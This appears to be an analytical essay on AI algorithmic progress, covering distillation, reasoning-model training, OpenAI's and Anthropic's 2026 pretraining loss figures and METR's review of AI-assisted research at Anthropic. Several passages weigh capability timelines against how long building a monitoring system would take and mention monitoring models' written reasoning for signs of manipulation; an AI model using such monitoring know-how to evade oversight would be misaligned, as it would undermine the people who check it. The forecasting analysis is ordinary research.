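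METR estimates that a 1% speedup took about $200 of human labour before the nineteenth record and about $2,500 afterwards, with no clear rise since. Two leading contestants said the cost had held steady because their tools and intuition had improved as good ideas became rarer. The estimates rest on interviews with those two people and on an AI model's guesses about working time. They also leave out the research behind the borrowed techniques, which makes the early gains look cheaper than they were.

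Small-scale tricks may not carry over to large models. When Jordan's group applied the October 2024 version to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it cut the cost of matching GPT-2 by a factor of 2.5. By then, the same methods had produced a gain of about 3.5x on the small model. The two figures are based on different measures of performance, but Jordan agrees that some of the methods are unlikely to scale.

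### Distillation

Distillation, in which a larger "teacher" model helps train a smaller "student", is another source of better training data. Ordinary text contains one continuation at each point, but the teacher can supply its probabilities for every possible continuation, or write full worked answers. The student learns more from each example and doesn't have to rediscover what the teacher learned from much more text.

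Byrnes believes distillation is the main reason the cost of running a model of a given quality falls about 3x a year. In the comments on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a reader objected that distillation should bring only a one-time gain, because small models improve greatly when developers first distil them but should then improve only as fast as the large ones. Byrnes replied that a better teacher could make up for a smaller student. For example, a student with 40 billion parameters distilled from a newer, better Claude model could get the same scores as one with 100 billion distilled from an older Claude model. The smaller student would cost about 2.5 times less to run, even though nobody had improved the distillation method. The reader accepted this for students of a fixed size.

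Each advance in the largest models therefore leads to a later advance in small ones. Developers behind the leader benefit most, because the leader has no better model to train on. The leader can still train a new model on answers that an earlier one reached after long reasoning, so that the new model needs less reasoning, but it must first spend the compute to generate those answers.

Distillation can also make a follower's progress look more sudden than the leader's. A company that distils from the best available model may improve little for months, then a lot within weeks of a new release.

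### When small steps arrive together

The speedrun has a second track, for a model with 350 million parameters. Its starting program also dates from May 2024 and took 5.8 hours. Nobody set a new record for almost eight months. In January 2025, Jordan scaled up the methods from the small track and cut the time to 29.3 minutes in a single entry. The next six records together brought a further 1.2x speedup.

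The same research that had produced 19 separate improvements on the small track produced a single 12x jump on the larger one, because nobody had applied any of it there in the meantime.

Companies also apply their findings in batches, since they cannot restart a large training run for every 1% gain. A developer that improves efficiency 6x a year and begins one major run each year will show a 6x step every time, which follows the ordinary trend. A jump above that trend requires a larger backlog of improvements, which could build up if a developer neglected one stage of training for several years before returning to it. This possibility matters for interpreting OpenAI's pretraining results in 2026.

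With effective compute growing 25x a year, a 12x gain puts a developer about nine months ahead of where it would otherwise be. The gain brings the first human-level system closer only if the developer was already in the lead, or if nobody had yet used the findings in a large model.

Anyone who had followed the small track could have predicted the 12x jump on the larger one. The leading companies do not publish most of their improvements, so outsiders usually cannot tell how many have accumulated until they see a finished model.

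## Training models to reason, 2024

Better data and training recipes made pretraining cheaper, but the new abilities of OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, came from post-training. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach the model to work through a problem in writing before answering. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the first reasoning model trained this way raised the top score by about as much as a year of earlier progress had, and the best scores have since risen more than twice as fast as before.

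### Learning from answers that a program can check

OpenAI has not published the details of its method, but a common version works as follows. The model makes, say, eight attempts at a mathematics problem, each with its own written working. A program compares the final answers with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 to each correct attempt and 0 to each wrong one. For each attempt, the training procedure then changes the model's parameters in proportion to

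(reward − average reward) × gradient of log *P*(attempt)

*P*(attempt) is the probability the model gave to the text it wrote, and the gradient is the change in parameters that raises this probability fastest. If two of the eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25. Each correct attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25, so the model becomes more likely to reason as it did in the correct attempts.

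If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. The method therefore needs a pretrained model that already solves such problems occasionally. It also needs answers that a program can check with little compute, so mathematics and coding suit it well.

The reward depends only on the final answer, so nobody has to show the model how to reason. It learns to write out long reasoning because doing so helps it answer correctly. A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so 5,000 tokens of working give it about 500 times as much computation as ten tokens. But the extra length is useful only if the model can recover from mistakes. If each of 100 steps is 99% reliable, the whole chain is correct 37% of the time. This rises to 61% if the model catches and corrects half of its mistakes, and to 90% if it catches and corrects nine tenths. According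 to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned in training to notice and correct its errors, break hard steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when one failed.

OpenAI tested the models on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high school students. With one attempt per problem, the earlier model GPT-4o solved 9%, o1-preview 45% and the full version of o1 74%. GPT-4o had not been trained to use extra computation, and taking its most common answer from 64 attempts raised its score only to 13%.

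The gains were much smaller on other tasks. On MMLU, the exam-like test, o1 scored 91% and GPT-4o 88%, and on some writing tasks people did not prefer o1-preview's answers to GPT-4o's. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on AIME rose smoothly with the logarithm of the compute used in reinforcement learning, and with the time the model spent thinking, which gave developers two new quantities to scale up.

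### The same loss with very different scores

In December 2026, Kaplan used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to show how much reinforcement learning can raise capability while pretraining loss barely changes. The following table combines his figures, as reported in Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), with Epoch AI's public index scores and error ranges.

| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
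|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.902–0.904 | 127 | 128 (118–131) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 | 142 (140–144) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 | 147 (144–149) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 (131–139) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 | 130 (fixed) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | | 133 | 134 (129–139) |
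| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | | 140 | 142 (138–143) |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses are not comparable, because each company uses its own test data. Within OpenAI's series, GPT-4.5 had a loss about 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher on Anthropic's index. At that rate, the difference in loss of at most 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3 would explain less than one of the 22 points that separate them.

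Task length shows the same contrast without using an index. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model should complete half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-4o has a time horizon of about five minutes and o3 about two hours. That increase is between four and five doublings, which would take roughly two and a half years at the long-run pace, but OpenAI released the models eleven months apart.

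On the public index, o3's lead over GPT-4o corresponds to roughly 100 times as much effective compute, using the slope that Ho and colleagues estimated from Meta's Llama models. The lowest Llama slope gives about 800 times, and the highest about 50. Not all of this is an efficiency gain, because reinforcement learning requires compute of its own and o3 also uses more compute to answer each question.

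The history fits the definition of an overhang. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 in March 2023, so OpenAI had a pretrained model nearly as good as o1's eighteen months before it released o1-preview. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes from the losses that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. He also notes a concern that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which might distort the comparison. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the same reasoning training would have worked as well on the original GPT-4.

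### Testing for a faster trend

A few striking pairs of models are not enough to show that progress as a whole sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether it had, using four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code.

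The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The simplest was a straight line. Another was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, and a third was a line that could bend once. The other five steepened gradually, from slight logarithmic acceleration to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. To compare the curves, they fitted each one to the data up to a certain date and measured how well it predicted the following six months, then added the next data point and repeated the test.

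Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The two separate lines gave the best predictions overall, with a one-off jump for reasoning models and a trend two to three times as fast. Several gradually steepening curves did nearly as well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning had not focused on tasks with so few attempts and no outside tools. It also notes that only a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

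The two-line result is more useful for explaining the past than it would have been for forecasting, since nobody outside the companies could have drawn the second line in mid-2024. It also can't isolate the cause, because within a few months developers increased reinforcement learning, let models use more compute per answer and had them write out their reasoning.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated a 90% acceleration in the best index score to April 2024, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. Reasoning could still have caused the change in the index, even though April is five months before o1-preview came out, because a fit that requires the old and new lines to meet will place the bend before a jump. With slopes of 6 and 14 points a year, two lines that cross in April are 3.3 points apart by September. The actual jump was about that size, from the previous record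 of 132.3 to o1-preview's 135.2.

The full o1 raised the record to 142.3 in December, 10 points above the last record set by a model without reasoning training, nearly seven months earlier. The old trend would have added 3.4 points in that time. The extra 6.6 points equal about 13 months of progress at the old rate, but this figure is rough because each score could be off by several points.

METR's results depend on which tasks it uses. In January 2026 it expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated how long the best models' time horizon took to double.

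| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row matches partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. The new tasks lowered the scores of two versions of GPT-4 and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. Uncertainty about how long humans need for the tasks matters less to the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, even though a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3.

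Measured by time horizon, progress after o1 looked faster but still gradual. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought much more reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached two to four hours, depending on the set of tasks. He concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, without any very large jumps.

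### What the choice of scale can explain

The claim that progress has doubled in speed requires a scale on which every point represents the same amount of progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such scale exists for AI. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, so the true course of progress could be quite different from the chart.

The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index illustrates the problem. Replace each capability *C* with *c* = 2^(*C*/10) and each difficulty *D* with *d* = 2^(*D*/10). The expected score becomes

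1 / (1 + (*d*/*c*)^*β*), where *β* = 10*α*/ln 2

This version predicts the same result for every model on every benchmark, but steady progress of ten points a year on the old scale becomes a doubling every year on the new one. Another scale, compressed at the upper end, could turn the acceleration of 2024 into steady progress. All of these scales fit the data equally well, so the data cannot show which one is right.

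In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which had no reasoning training, and two days later o3, which did. They scored 137 and 147 on the public index, with error ranges that do not overlap. Rescaling the index could not remove this gap, so the jump is well supported. The claim of a trend two to three times as fast is weaker, because reasoning models occupy the upper part of the scale, where a point might represent less progress. METR's measure uses a more natural unit, time, but treating a move from one hour to two as equal to a move from eight to sixteen is also a choice.

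Another objection is that the acceleration may be limited to work that programs can check. Apart from WeirdML, the measures Epoch AI tested concentrate on programming and mathematics. METR later included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations AI models designed for them useful, and that models were worse than humans at grading philosophical arguments.

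*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from index scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A forecast of human-level AI based on the faster trend could therefore be too early if much of the remaining work is hard to check.

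### Whether the effect is temporary

Some forecasters expected the faster trend to end soon. Reinforcement learning began with a small share of training compute, so companies could increase the amount it used much faster than their total compute. If it started at 1% of the compute used for pretraining and this ratio rose tenfold each year, the two would be equal after two years, and from then on neither could grow much faster than the company's total. One forecast from 2025 put the combined effect at less than a year of extra progress if the acceleration stopped soon. In another, from early 2026, the old pace would return in 2026 or 2027, after a gain of about two years.

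The slowdown had not appeared in the index by September 2026. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 about thirteen months later, a gain of about 15 points a year. At the old rate, the score would have risen only to about 157.

Time horizons also kept growing. In January 2026, when the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, already considered her forecasts much too conservative. METR's estimate had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.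 In November, METR used much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

These figures also give a rough estimate of the total effect so far. GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023. If the time horizon of the best model had doubled every 196 days from then, it would have reached about two and a half hours by February 2026. Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, was about 15 months ahead of that trend, with a range of 7 to 31 months based on its confidence interval. The forecast of less than a year was probably too low, though the range includes values under a year.

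The explanation behind the forecasts could still be right. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since February 2026, and Anthropic's index turned upward again that year, so new sources of progress may have replaced one that was fading.

### Who had warning

OpenAI reportedly had prototypes of its reasoning models by late 2023, which would have given insiders most of a year's notice. The public could use o1-preview on the day OpenAI announced it. People outside the company saw test results for the full o1 about twelve weeks before they could use it.

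The general idea was publicly known, but outsiders lacked reliable evidence that it had worked. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* describes combining language models with the reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a long-standing goal of many leading laboratories.

In January 2025, four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. R1 scored 139 on the public index, four points more than o1-preview. A safety measure that depended on OpenAI being the only company with the method would have lasted four months.

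If a monitoring system again takes 18 months to build, a team that began when o1-preview came out would have finished in March 2026, after the best time horizon had grown from minutes to about 12 hours. A team inside OpenAI that began with the prototypes in late 2023 would have finished around May 2025, a month after the release of o3. Early disclosure of the prototypes could have given outsiders up to ten more months, but they still would not have finished before o3 was released.

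Reasoning models brought some safety benefits with them. In OpenAI's tests, o1-preview responded safely to 93% of difficult prompts designed to defeat its safeguards, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. Developers could also monitor the written reasoning for signs of manipulation, provided that it was readable and matched how the model actually reached its answers. To help preserve this form of oversight, OpenAI chose not to train the reasoning itself to follow its content rules. Developers could begin monitoring as soon as they had a reasoning model, so in this case part of the preparation took much less time than the fourth premise assumes.

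## OpenAI's pretraining results in 2026

Reasoning training raised the scores of OpenAI's models from 2024 onwards, while their pretraining loss hardly changed. In 2026 the loss began to fall much faster than it had before. Outsiders learned this on 22 November 2026, when Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to support a proposal that companies adopt common limits. He acknowledged that the figures would help competitors judge OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety standards were urgent enough to justify publishing them.

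### Thirteen models, one sample of code

The data cover thirteen base models, which have finished pretraining but had no post-training. OpenAI tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training text. The table gives some of the results, as reported by overfeed.news and the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the typical probability that the model gave to the token that came next.

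| Model | Date | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

GPT-5.2, from December 2025, was still close to GPT-4. Mowshowitz says the improvement began with GPT-5.3, but notes that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5. Most of the fall therefore came after GPT-5.5.

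The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. OpenAI tested every model on the same sample, so its size should not distort comparisons between models very much. The larger risk is that a change could lower the loss on a small sample of one company's code but help with little else. For example, adding more code to the training text would probably lower this loss without improving the model overall. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the share of code in the mix as an example of the unglamorous decisions that may still improve pretraining.

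The change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could also distort the curve. Loss is an average per token, so if a new tokenizer's tokens are 5% longer, a model that predicts the text equally well will have a loss about 5% higher. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the real fall from GPT-4 to GPT-4o could be about 0.05 rather than the apparent 0.006, and loss would have fallen more during the flat years than the curve shows. The fall in 2026 would remain, unless OpenAI switched to shorter tokens that year.

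### A line with one bend

Two days after OpenAI published the data, Cotra and Denain and their METR colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two straight segments to them, leaving out the internal model:

loss = *L* − 0.022(*t* − *τ*) before the bend

loss = *L* − 0.156(*t* − *τ*) after the bend

Here *t* is the date in years, *τ* is the date of the bend (February 2026), and *L* is the loss at that date. The second slope is 7.1 times the first. The loss fell by 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released nineteen months apart. At the old rate, that fall would have taken more than six years.

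The steep segment includes only six models at most, since at least seven of the thirteen came out before 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR estimates a speed-up of four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend. The earlier segment is not very straight, since most of its fall came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

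The fit has too few points to distinguish a trend break from a jump. Two or three large steps in quick succession would look like a steep slope, and only later models can show whether the slope lasts.

METR's post also discusses what other data would help. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would distinguish efficiency gains from the effect of larger training runs. Losses on ordinary prose would test whether the improvement is specific to code. The start and end dates of each pretraining run would also be useful, because the chart uses release dates, and a company may hold a finished base model for months.

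### Compute, AI assistance and better methods

OpenAI had more compute in 2026. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* forecast that one-gigawatt data centre sites for a single AI company, such as OpenAI's in Abilene, would be finished that year. The company also moved chips from other projects to its language models. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* describes a plan to shut down the video app Sora, partly to free capacity for a model codenamed Spud. But OpenAI had reportedly finished pretraining Spud by then, so those chips could help only with Spud's later stages and its successors.

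Ordinary growth in compute also looks too small to explain the fall in loss. GPT-4.5 was larger than GPT-4o, and its loss was 0.028 lower. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss was 0.143 lower than GPT-4o's, about five times the reduction. OpenAI has not published the compute behind these models, but if GPT-4.5 needed three times as much as GPT-4o, five such steps would multiply compute by about 240. Growth of 5x a year gives only 56x over the thirty months between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra. Compute alone would be enough only if GPT-4.5 had needed little more than twice GPT-4o's compute, and if each later step had multiplied compute by no more than the first.

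A second possibility is that AI systems sped up OpenAI's research. According to an OpenAI report on its own work, summarized in *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026), researchers' use of AI coding tools rose by about 900% between July and November. Code written per person also rose steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher levelled off.

The July surge in the use of AI tools is unlikely to have caused the break, because the loss began falling faster five months earlier, in February, and a model released in February depends on research from the year before. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) guesses that better algorithms take three to six months longer to show up in pretraining than in post-training. If so, the July tools could have influenced the internal model from November, but not the base model that OpenAI finished around March. Researchers also used AI tools before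 July, so a smaller early effect is possible.

That leaves better methods and data as the likely source of most of the improvement. It does not settle when OpenAI found them.

### Two years of research in one model

In remarks from the spring, quoted on the programming podcast CoRecursive, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Spud a new base model and said it contained "maybe two years' worth of research that is coming to fruition". The writer gw builds on this in *gw's Shortform* (2026), and regards it as basically common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In gw's account, OpenAI then fixed the problem, applied the ordinary research that had accumulated, and used the larger clusters it now had for a few increasingly large runs.

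This is an overhang in both senses of the term, because the same obstacle had caused unapplied research and unused compute to accumulate. Steady work can then produce a jump. Suppose a company's researchers improve efficiency 3x each year and its chips allow training runs 4x larger each year, but a fault ruins every large run. Small experiments still work, so the research continues at the same pace. After two years, the company has a 9x efficiency gain and 16x as much compute available. When it fixes the fault, its effective compute can rise 144-fold.

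A cautious company might spread this over three runs in eight months, each with about 5.2 times the effective compute of the last. Outsiders would see two flat years, then eight months of extremely fast progress. If they fitted a line with one bend, they would find a large acceleration. After those eight months, growth would return to 12x a year.

The known dates fit this account reasonably well. Spud appeared around March, close to METR's bend. gw guesses from labels in OpenAI's chart that GPT-6.2 Astra's base model followed five or six months later. By outside estimates, the largest training runs take three to four months, so there was time for another scale-up or several overlapping ones.

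The chart also suggests that OpenAI in 2026 was making up for earlier slow progress, as gw's account implies. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out roughly a year apart. At that rate, it would have reached about 0.62 by November 2026, well below the internal model's 0.732. This extrapolation is rough, because it relies on only two models and further reductions become harder as the loss approaches its minimum.

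Most of the evidence for that account is indirect. Brockman was promoting an unreleased model, and OpenAI has not described the failed runs. gw does not claim certainty, but calls the explanation the null hypothesis to beat and criticizes METR for leaving it out. The explanation fits the dates better than any other so far, and it would make the break a jump. But OpenAI says in its post that a similar "avalanche" of fundamental pretraining advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027. A backlog could produce a second set of such advances only if much of it were still unused.

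### Why scores on broad tests did not bend

Techkoll reports that neither the METR Capability Index (MCI) nor the Epoch Capabilities Index has a break in early 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss changed. If pretraining loss tracked general ability closely, OpenAI's test scores should have turned sharply upward then. METR updated its measurements of publicly available models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November.

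On Anthropic's version of the index, OpenAI's score rose more slowly in the period that included the large improvement in pretraining. It gained 22 points in the eleven months from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in loss, and 27 points in the nineteen months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, while the loss fell by 0.141. Anthropic tests OpenAI's models as the public gets them and its own at their best internal settings, but this does not affect a comparison among OpenAI's models.

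A sevenfold acceleration would have been hard to miss. OpenAI's score on Epoch AI's public index rose from 135 for o1-preview in September 2024 to 152 for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, or about 13 points a year. At seven times that rate, it would have risen about 70 points between February and November 2026, far more than the 27 points OpenAI gained on Anthropic's index in the nineteen months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

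Kinniment, Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a possible explanation in a METR note of 5 December. Models differ in how well they predict a single token and in how well they use a long series of tokens to solve a problem. The loss measures only the first ability, but both indexes reward both abilities because they let models write at length. OpenAI may have improved mainly the second ability until 2025 and relied more on the first in 2026.

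Suppose that before 2026 better prediction added 2 points a year to the index and better use of long outputs added 12. If those contributions then changed to 10 and 4, the index would still rise by 14 points a year, even though the contribution from better prediction, which the loss measures, would be five times as large.

This explanation requires progress from reinforcement learning to slow down just as progress from pretraining speeds up. That timing is more likely because a company that moves people and chips back to pretraining has fewer left for reinforcement learning. dprkay also suspects that reinforcement learning already takes such a large share of training compute that the share could not double again. METR presents the explanation as a hypothesis, in a series of unfinished notes that get less review than its reports.

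The timing of earlier changes supports the idea that progress has two separate sources. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) points out that the whole industry's best index score rose faster in 2024 because OpenAI, which was then setting the records, sped up. The slope of OpenAI's scores roughly doubled when reasoning models arrived, then stayed constant. OpenAI's capability trend therefore changed more than a year before its loss trend did.

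There are also less interesting explanations. Benchmark designers respond to what models can do, and dprkay thinks this may bias such indexes toward straight lines. The indexes also exclude OpenAI's internal model, which has the lowest loss. An ability that few benchmarks cover could have improved greatly without moving a broad score, as may have happened in research mathematics.

### Anthropic's steadier curve

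On 4 December, Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's losses. 机器之心 reports these values:

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
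| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, because their test data differ and so, as Faisal notes, do their units. Some code is much more predictable than other code, and the unit can change the figure severalfold. For example, a loss of 0.9 per token is a loss of 0.3 per character if tokens average three characters. The numbers therefore do not mean that Claude predicts text three times as well as OpenAI's models.

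Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then at a rate of about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the November model. This doubling may overstate the change, because the second figure compares a released model with an unreleased one, and Anthropic may have had better internal models in April too. METR also thinks Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026 than before, but that the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept declining in earlier years while OpenAI's was relatively flat.

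Percentage changes can be roughly compared because they do not depend on the unit. OpenAI's loss fell by 19% from GPT-4o in May 2024 to its internal model of November 2026. Anthropic's loss also fell by 19% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to its internal model of November 2026. The match is partly luck, because percentages still depend on how predictable the test text is. But one would expect similar declines if the two companies made similar progress overall and OpenAI applied most of its improvements late in the period.

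### When the loss might reach 0.70

Overfeed.news reports that OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.70. When that happens depends heavily on whether the 2026 improvement was a one-time jump or a lasting change in the trend. The following dates assume constant rates of decline from the internal model's 0.732 in November 2026.

| Yearly fall in loss | Basis | Reaches 0.70 | Reaches 0.68 |
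|---|---|---|---|
| 0.156 | METR's slope after the bend | February 2027 | March 2027 |
| 0.069 | Average from GPT-4o to the internal model | May 2027 | August 2027 |
| 0.022 | METR's slope before the bend | May 2028 | Spring 2029 |

The middle row is the most natural forecast on gw's account because it spreads the backlog over the years in which it built up. The top row assumes that the pace of 2026 continues, and the bottom row assumes that OpenAI's pretraining stalls again. An 18-month project to build a monitoring system, begun on the day OpenAI published its data, would finish in May 2028. At the slowest of the three rates, OpenAI would enter the window at about that time, but at the other two it would have passed through the window at least nine months earlier.

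Nobody knows what a model with a loss of 0.70 will be able to do. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

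## AI-assisted research at Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI's researchers adopted AI tools on a large scale too late to explain the break in its pretraining loss. The evidence that AI is speeding up research is stronger at Anthropic. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, and credits most of the current speed-up to AI. If AI helps find efficiency gains, and those gains produce AI that is better at research, progress could keep accelerating. That would leave much less time to prepare safety measures than a single jump would.

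### Eleven weeks inside the company

Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The review ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews with staff.

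Anthropic gave METR figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, along with benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models and had no access to them. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

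Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report before publication. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers speed up their work. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could state its main conclusions and indicate where they depended on redacted evidence. Outsiders can therefore examine the trend in benchmark scores, but they must rely on METR's judgment about its cause.

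### A doubling, within wide limits

The public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's main analysis, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR says most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The estimate therefore again depends on the choice of scale.

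The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR does not decide between these explanations.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that adding the latest unreleased models also raised the estimate, from about 1.7 to 1.9. He thinks one could still argue from the released models alone for a single step at Mythos Preview in April 2026 and no other change in pace, but the internal models rule that out.

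A jump followed by a smaller trend break remains possible. When dprkay redrew METR's graph without the smaller Sonnet models, the data fitted a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the jump may have come from Mythos Preview using more compute than Anthropic's usual trend would imply. Leaked information placed the model in a new tier, larger than the company's Opus series. METR, which saw the compute figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration as a whole.

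At the earlier growth rate of 25x a year, a capability that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute is about 26 months away. If progress is 1.4 times as fast, that falls to about 18 months, and if it is 1.9 times as fast, to about 14. An 18-month project to build a monitoring system would finish just in time at the 1.4x rate and four months late at the 1.9x rate, unless AI sped up the project as well. A one-off efficiency gain would have to be about 26x to bring the capability forward as much as the 1.9x rate does.

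METR's overall judgment also draws on the redacted evidence. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, those with clear instructions and gradable results. A rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not have surprised them.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR subjectively estimates that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 without AI. METR thinks other factors probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

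Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher said in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause.

In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treats this as very loose evidence. People can misjudge such effects badly. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but it is still hard to judge one's own speed.

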